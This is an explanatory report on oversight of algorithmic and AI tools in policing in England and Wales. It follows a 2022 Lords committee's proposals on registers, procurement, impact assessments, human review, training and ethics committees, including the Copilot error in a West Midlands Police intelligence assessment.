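A related worry is that a compulsory form becomes a box-ticking exercise. For example, 1,000 people might pass through custody, of whom 100 go on to commit a violent offence within a year. If a tool flags 120 people as high risk and 50 of them commit such an offence, the force can truthfully report that the tool was 88% accurate, because it was right about those 50 and about 830 of the people it did not flag. Yet 70 of the 120 people it flagged committed no violent offence in that year, and software that flagged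 nobody would have been 90% accurate.

A form with a box marked "accuracy" would be easy to complete but close to worthless. The police force should state on the form how many people the tool wrongly flagged and how many offenders it missed, and someone outside the force should check the answers. A voluntary form would need the same questions, so the danger of box-ticking is hardly an argument for keeping it voluntary.

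In 2023, ministers gave a different reason for keeping the standard out of law, saying that it was still developing and that legislation might make it harder to keep up with the technology. In the written answer, published by Parallel Parliament, they also admitted that the government had "no comprehensive view of the full range" of automated decision-making tools in public authorities. The committee's proposal had largely addressed the concern about speed, because the Act could have required publication and left the template to regulations.

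### What voluntary and compulsory disclosure produced

The voluntary pilot began slowly. When the legal scholar Sanchez-Graells, in *Algorithmic transparency*, reviewed its results, public bodies had published four disclosures.

The government later made the standard compulsory for its departments (Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025)). The requirement also covers bodies that operate at arm's length from ministers, if they provide public or frontline services or deal directly with the public (Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025)). Departments had until the end of 2025 to publish records for all relevant tools they had identified by March that year. They met the target, and the total reached 125 records, with more to come, according to *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, an article on the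 OECD's AI website.

The rise from four to 125 is hard to reconcile with the fear that compulsion would reduce disclosure, although other factors may also have contributed to it. Departments had more tools by then, more practice with the form and a deadline. The rise also shows that a firm instruction from central government can work on departments without an Act of Parliament. Ministers cannot instruct police forces in the same way, because chief constables are operationally independent, so the argument for legislation is stronger for the police than for departments.

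The standard does not bind the police. In Parallel Parliament's *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill [HL] Debate*, a peer lists local authorities and police forces among the gaps in its coverage. In February 2026, when an MP asked whether the technology department kept or planned a register of AI systems across government, the minister pointed to the same standard (Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026)). The mandatory part of the committee's proposal therefore now covers central government, including the Home Office, but not the 43 police forces that prompted it.

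### The researchers' map

Academics made a list of police tools in the absence of an official one. PROBabLE Futures, a four-year, £4.2 million research project led by Northumbria University, studies probabilistic AI, meaning systems that output likelihoods rather than certainties. *Mapping the Probabilistic AI Ecosystem in Criminal Justice in England and Wales* (2025), an interim report from the project, sets out a method for classifying each tool and placing it at a stage of the criminal justice process. Marion Oswald, who advised the committee in 2022, co-wrote the report.

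The team spent a year building an interactive map and interviewed police officers, officials and others between May 2025 and January 2026. It identified 70 tools, according to Northumbria University's *AI in policing* (2026). They include software that sorts calls to police contact centres, software that drafts witness statements, digital forensics and facial recognition. Statewatch's *England and Wales growing gap between power and regulation of police AI* notes that facial recognition is only a small part of police AI, although it is the technology the government has promised to legislate on.

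The figure of 70 includes tools on trial or still in development, so fewer may be in regular use. Researchers may also have missed some tools, because they can map only what they find or what people agree to tell them. The figure counts tools rather than deployments, and several forces may use the same one. The map is still a great improvement on 2022, when the committee could not give a number.

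The project's final report, *The Use of Probabilistic AI in Law Enforcement* (2026), raises a problem that a register with one entry per tool could miss. One AI system's output may feed into another automated process. For instance, transcription software might get a word wrong in a recorded interview, a second program might include the error in a case summary, and a third might use the summary to rank the case by urgency. Each tool's entry could be accurate without any of them describing this chain. A good register would also record where each tool's output goes next. Police Professional's *Safeguards can't keep up with AI in policing* (2026) reported that the researchers made 26 recommendations, including mandatory transparency and public registries.

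### The PoliceAI register

PoliceAI, the new national centre, has promised its own public registry of AI tools in use across policing, to be developed with CENTRIC, a research centre at Sheffield Hallam University, according to the government announcement *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime*. The registry is meant to include details of testing, governance checks and the safeguards on each deployment (Digital Watch's *UK to launch national centre for AI in policing*). This would give the public much of what the committee wanted, but not a certificate.

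In June 2026, police chiefs expected a first version in the autumn, according to the NPCC's *New AI centre to free up frontline time*. By early December, there was no clear sign that it had appeared.

The register's value will depend on which tools it includes. The centre's director, Alex Murray, promised to explain how "our chosen tools" work, which could mean only the products that PoliceAI has selected. The government's phrase, tools "in use across policing", would also cover software that a single force had bought or built. Even that wording might leave out trials, although a trial on real suspects can do as much harm as a finished product.

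The entries will also need to include unflattering facts. Publicity for PoliceAI included a kidnapping case in which software reviewed 800 hours of footage in three hours and helped to produce an early guilty plea. But a defence lawyer would want to know how often the software misses a relevant scene, including one that might clear the suspect, and one successful case does not show that.

A promise by PoliceAI to publish a register is weaker than a legal duty on forces to report their tools for the register. Without such a duty, forces with the most embarrassing tools would have the least reason to submit entries, and readers could not tell whether a force missing from the register had no AI or had not replied. On 25 November 2026, the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee opened an inquiry into how police forces are using new technologies (Home Affairs Committee's *New inquiry* (2026)),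 a question the Lords had found hard to answer four years earlier.

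## Buying tools, training users and local ethics committees

Even with a certificate and a register entry from outside the police force, someone in the force would still have to choose a product, work out whom it might harm, and notice when it is wrong. The committee made proposals for each stage.

### The sales pitch

Police officers who buy software often know less about it than the people selling it. Hamwee told the Lords that the committee had heard "some horror stories" about sales pitches. Baroness Sanderson quoted a developer as saying that salespeople "shout a number that they do not understand", according to Hansard. NCC Group, a cybersecurity company, had told the committee that many sellers' claims about machine learning products lacked proof or independent verification.

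A supplier might describe a facial recognition system as 99% accurate after testing it on well-lit passport photographs, when the police force buying it wants to search stills from a nightclub's CCTV. To interpret the figure, the force needs to know which images the supplier used and whose faces were in them, but the supplier may refuse to say. The Metropolitan Police told the committee that vendors had been "reluctant to share information" on grounds of commercial confidentiality. According to Computer Weekly, Karen Yeung feared that some vendors would use intellectual property rights to make "empty promises" about how representative their training data was. Secrecy did not excuse the police in the Bridges case, so a force carries the legal risk for a product it may be unable to inspect.

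Sandra Wachter, an Oxford researcher in the law and ethics of AI who gave evidence to the inquiry, doubted that police technology suppliers' secrecy was technically necessary. In Computer Weekly's *AI researcher says police tech suppliers are hostile to transparency*, she summed up their position as "we don't necessarily want to tell you". She had advised the police to use their purchasing power to demand access for testing. Trusted experts could then examine the system, and the public would see the test results.

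Wachter and her colleagues also developed counterfactual explanations, which show what would have to be different for a person's result to change. A man rated high risk by a tool might learn that he would have been rated medium risk with one fewer arrest on his record. He could then check whether the police had recorded an arrest by mistake, and the supplier would not have to reveal its code.

Hamwee also wanted to know who owned the data that a force puts into a product and the results that come out. The committee tried to obtain a sample contract but could not, again because of commercial confidentiality. Ownership matters most when a force wants to change supplier. If the old supplier keeps ten years of analysed crime reports in a format that only its own software can read, the force may lose them by switching to a better product. In a passage of the committee's report reproduced as *The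 inquiry and the Committee’s work*, Elizabeth Joh, an American law professor, similarly warned that "no free offer is ever truly free" and that a customer may find it costly to opt out after a free trial.

### Proficient customers

Police forces would still choose among certified products, but the committee wanted better procurement guidelines and extra support to help them become "proficient customers". Certification would address the untested claims, while forces would need the guidelines and support for other parts of buying, such as agreeing the contract and deciding whether they needed the product at all.

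A model contract would probably help police forces most. It could give each force ownership of its records and results, let independent experts test the system, require notice of software updates, and stop the supplier from using victims' data to improve products for other customers. A small force with no specialist lawyer could insist on these terms because every other force did too.

A proficient customer also needs to know what conditions were like before a tool was introduced. David Tucker of the College of Policing, the professional body for the police, told the committee that forces should understand the problem they were trying to solve. Where they could not test a product in advance, he wanted "clear baselines" for judging it later, according to Computer Weekly's *Police tech introduced with little scrutiny or training*. If burglary falls by 12% after a force buys a forecasting tool,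 but also falls by 10% in similar areas without it, the tool's effect is probably closer to two percentage points than 12.

The government replied that the police were already responsible for buying safe and lawful products. According to Hansard, Lord Sharpe told the Lords that forces must make "justifiable decisions during procurement, development and deployment" and review them regularly. That is the right standard, but a force cannot justify buying a product if the supplier won't tell it how the product performs.

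### National procurement

Labour's white paper of January 2026 would take much of this choice away from local forces. It said that the adoption of technology varied "markedly across forces" and that the police were "radically under-utilising" technology and data, according to UK Parliament's *Technology in policing*. The government proposed that a new National Police Service buy technology nationally, to save money through economies of scale and deploy new products faster.

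The committee had also complained about 43 police forces acting separately, but it recommended testing tools centrally and letting each force buy its own. The white paper's plan centralises the buying, and its stated aims are to cut costs and speed up the process.

A national buyer would have a much stronger negotiating position than a single police force. A supplier that refused to let the National Police Service test its system could lose most of the market in England and Wales, rather than one sale. One well-drafted contract could also settle who owns the data for every force. But a bad choice would affect every force at once, and a force that disliked the product might have no alternative. National procurement therefore makes independent testing before purchase more important.

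Central projects can also fail before anyone uses them. When the Home Affairs Committee opened its November 2026 inquiry, it noted that attempts to modernise the Police National Database had ended because they did not meet acceptable "time, cost and quality standards". The committee's chair, Dame Karen Bradley, asked whether a more centralised strategy would bring greater benefits more quickly and cheaply, and what the risks were.

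The inquiry will take written evidence until 3 February 2027. It asks how to balance national direction with local flexibility, what can be learned from earlier national procurement projects, and what governance would keep police use of technology proportionate. Many of its other questions concern savings and barriers to adoption. None directly addresses suppliers' secrecy or officers' deference to software, though witnesses could raise both under the question on governance.

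### A new assessment for each new use

Once a force had chosen an advanced tool, the committee wanted it to be required to carry out a comprehensive impact assessment each time it used the tool "in a new context or for a new purpose", as AIhub reports. For example, transcription software that works well on interviews in a quiet police station would need another assessment before officers used it in a new context, such as on body-worn video from a noisy street. Searching the transcripts for signs of gang membership would be a new purpose and would also require an assessment.

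The assessment would cover bias, the weaknesses of the technology and its data, and the wider effects on society and equality. SCL adds that the last part should be "discursive" and explain any public consultation, so a force could not complete it with ticks and scores alone. The force would also have to keep the assessment up to date and open to public scrutiny.

Data protection law already requires an impact assessment when processing personal data is likely to create a high risk to people's rights, but there is no general duty to publish it. The existing assessment is also narrower than the committee's version. A burglary forecast might use little personal data and still send more patrols to a poor estate, and the committee's version would require the police force to discuss this effect.

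Publication matters because the force is assessing its own plans. Lord Paddick, a Liberal Democrat peer and former senior police officer, told the Lords that mandatory assessments were a safeguard provided they were "objective and independent". The committee's proposal provided for public scrutiny but did not require an independent author. Computer Weekly's *Met Palantir pilot* (June 2026) examined the Metropolitan Police's data protection assessment for its trial of Foundry, a data analysis platform made by the American company Palantir. The article identified gaps in governance concerning surveillance, transparency and consultation with staff. Outsiders can find such gaps only if they can read the assessment, and their findings are most useful to the force before the trial begins.

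### A human who clicks "approve"

Ministers' main reassurance was that people, not machines, would make the decisions. Priti Patel, then Home Secretary, told the committee that there would always be a human in the loop, and Sharpe said that the officer would always decide whether to arrest. Hamwee replied that clicking a button on a screen was not enough if the person started by assuming that the computer was right.

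An officer reviewing a risk score may have thirty more to review before her shift ends, and she may have no separate information to check it against. If she overrules the tool and the suspect then attacks someone, she will have to explain why she ignored a warning, whereas if she accepts a wrong score, she can say that she followed the system. She might therefore approve nearly everything, even though she has full authority to refuse.

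The committee preferred a witness's idea that the machine should be in the loop of human decision-making. For instance, a custody sergeant could write down his own assessment of a suspect before seeing the software's score, then explain any change of mind. This would take longer and remove some of the promised savings, so it makes most sense for decisions that affect someone's liberty.

### The new law on automated decisions

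The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed the rules for decisions made without a human. Previously, a police force could not use software alone to make a decision with a significant adverse effect on someone unless another law required or authorised it. Since February 2026, a force may make many such decisions this way if it tells the person about the decision and lets them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention.

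Stricter limits remain for decisions that rely on sensitive data, such as ethnicity, health or the biometric data in a face scan. Police can withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but a human must then reconsider the decision as soon as is reasonably practicable.

The Act moves away from the committee's position by allowing more automated decisions. But it adopts part of the committee's argument by treating a decision as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement". An officer who approves a decision without considering it should therefore not count as meaningfully involved. Ministers can specify in regulations what does count, so the strength of this safeguard will depend largely on how strict those regulations are.

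### The match that never happened

The safeguards for automated decisions do not help when a human relies on false information from a machine to make a decision. In January 2026, Craig Guildford, chief constable of West Midlands Police, told the Home Affairs Committee that an error in a police intelligence assessment had come from Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose AI assistant. The assessment referred to an earlier match between the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham that had never taken place. It had supported a decision to bar Maccabi fans from a match at Aston Villa in Birmingham in November 2025.

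Guildford had told the MPs that an officer found the match through an ordinary internet search. He retired within days of the correction, after the Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, said she had lost confidence in him. The invented match was one of several errors in the force's case, so Copilot's error alone does not explain the ban.

Humans were involved at every stage. An officer put the match into the assessment, senior officers relied on the document, and the local safety advisory group considered it. Any of them could have checked West Ham's fixtures in a minute or two. The chief constable's first explanation also suggests that the force did not know which of its documents contained AI output, which makes such output much harder to check.

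Copilot also differs from the tools that most concerned the Lords committee in 2022. It produces fluent text on almost any subject, and an officer can use it for an intelligence assessment even if the force never approved it for that purpose. *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* (Thorne, 2026) reports that police forces in England and Wales were told in October 2026 to pause some uses of generative AI in criminal justice work, including preparing court statements.

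### Training and better screens

The committee wanted compulsory training for officers and officials who use advanced tools, and for people who work in the administration of justice. The training would apply the Information Commissioner's principles on meaningful interaction with technology. Sanderson told the Lords that the lack of any such requirement was one of the things she had found most shocking. Repeating a comparison from the Alan Turing Institute workshop, she said that a car needs an MOT (the annual roadworthiness test) and its driver needs a licence, but police technology had no equivalent of either.

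The government answered that it could not impose training because the College of Policing and the Judicial College were responsible for it. This is a good reason in the case of judges, since ministers should not tell courts how to weigh evidence. It is less convincing for the police, because the College of Policing is an arm's-length body of the Home Office and ministers could at least have asked it to set a requirement.

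Live facial recognition was a partial exception. Sharpe said that the College's 2022 guidance required chief officers to ensure training on the technology's capabilities, how to respond to an alert and its effects on the people it scans.

In June 2025, the College of Policing added national guidance on data ethics and data-driven technologies, along with practical advice on choosing, testing and introducing AI tools. The College's *New technology guidance and APPs published* (2025) presents these as a consistent framework for all forces, but does not announce compulsory training for everyone who uses AI. Officers must take APP (authorised professional practice) into account, but may depart from it with good reason. In *Demand Limits on Police AI*, Liberty is still asking for every officer who uses AI to understand its limits.

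Training works better if the software gives officers something to question. The committee wanted suppliers to build explanations into their products and to show on screen how certain a result was. If a custody tool displays only "HIGH RISK", the sergeant has little to question and may simply agree. The tool could instead show that 40 of every 100 people with this score later committed a violent offence, that it had little data on people of the suspect's age, and that most of the score came from arrests that never led to a conviction. The sergeant would then know that most people with the same score did not commit such an offence, and which parts of the record to check.

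Lord Hope supported this recommendation because lawyers could use the explanation to cross-examine witnesses about the result. However, a plausible explanation can also make a wrong answer more persuasive.

### Checking the checkers

The committee also asked for inspections of how police forces enable people to challenge algorithmic results and whether users are properly trained. An inspector could start with how often officers overrule the tool, but this figure is hard to interpret. If the tool is right 98% of the time, a perfect reviewer would overrule it in only 2% of cases, which is close to the rate for an inattentive reviewer who never overrules it.

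A better test would be to plant known errors in a training exercise. If an inspector adds 50 false results and officers reject only ten, they have caught 20% of the errors. A force whose tool makes 100 mistakes a month could then expect its officers to miss about 80. The inspector could repeat the exercise after training, or with a different screen, to see whether officers catch a larger share.

The committee wanted the Home Office, the Ministry of Justice and the College of Policing to research how predictions affect decisions and when people are most likely to engage with them properly. Researchers could give the same case files to two groups of sergeants, show the risk score to only one group, and compare their decisions. They could also include some deliberately wrong scores to measure how far a bad prediction leads sergeants to depart from the evidence.

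The government was more receptive here. Lord Hope welcomed its promise to work with the justice system towards "better long term research and evaluation" of predictive algorithms. But such research could take years, and police forces were already using the tools.

### Ethics committees

A tool can work as advertised and have well-trained users but still be wrong to use. According to SCL's summary, the committee proposed that the Home Office "encourage and facilitate the development of local or regional specialist ethics committees". It separately proposed a statutory national data ethics body, which would also serve as a central source of best practice.

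Accounts differ on whether the local committees, like the national body, would have a statutory basis. Computer Weekly reported that they would, and Sanderson, who had helped to write the report, spoke of "statutory specialist ethics committees" in the debate. SCL mentions a statutory requirement only for the national body.

In its formal response, quoted by Computer Weekly, the government refused to require ethics groups in every force or to make them statutory, arguing that only MPs and elected Police and Crime Commissioners could act on behalf of the public. Sharpe added that a statutory panel might override local decisions and locally elected officials. He was also not persuaded by the idea of a national statutory ethics committee, but said the government would support non-statutory models.

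A committee that only advises cannot override anyone, so his objection would be serious only if the panels had a veto. A committee's advice could also give a commissioner the expertise that Lord Hunt thought commissioners lacked. The government could have accepted the recommendation as SCL records it without passing a law or taking power from an elected official.

West Midlands Police already had such a committee. The force and its commissioner set it up in 2019, with outside members expert in fields such as law and data science. The force's data scientists bring it proposals, and members can advise the chief constable and the commissioner to proceed, make changes, provide more information or stop. The chief constable still decides, but the committee publishes papers and minutes, so the public can compare the advice with what the force does.

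Some of the Lords attended a meeting of the West Midlands committee, and Hamwee said that she was "very impressed". Marion Oswald, their specialist adviser, chaired the committee at the time, so they knew this model particularly well.

In 2019, committee members raised questions about possible bias in a tool meant to identify offenders who were likely to move on to more serious crime. The following year, they considered a Home Office-funded system for predicting who would commit gun or knife violence. Its developers had found a coding error that made the predictions look much more accurate than they were. The members unanimously advised the force against continuing with the system in its existing form and left a public record of their reasons. Police never used the system in operations.

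It is harder to say how well ethics committees work in general. *Police ethics committees in England and Wales*, a 2021 survey by Snelling, Macvean and Lewis, found two types of committee sharing the name, one of which was discursive and advisory, and little research on their effectiveness.

The Copilot case showed that even a good committee, though it can review proposals from data scientists, cannot review a question that an officer types into a chatbot while writing an assessment. To cover this use, a committee would need to examine the force's general rules on AI assistants and see a sample of the documents written with them.

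Elworthy (2026) reports in *New Cambridgeshire panel to scrutinise police use of AI* that Cambridgeshire is getting its own panel of independent experts, amid concerns about transparency, fairness and public trust. The panel's influence will depend on whether its members see tools before the police deploy them and can publish their advice, including advice that the chief constable rejects.
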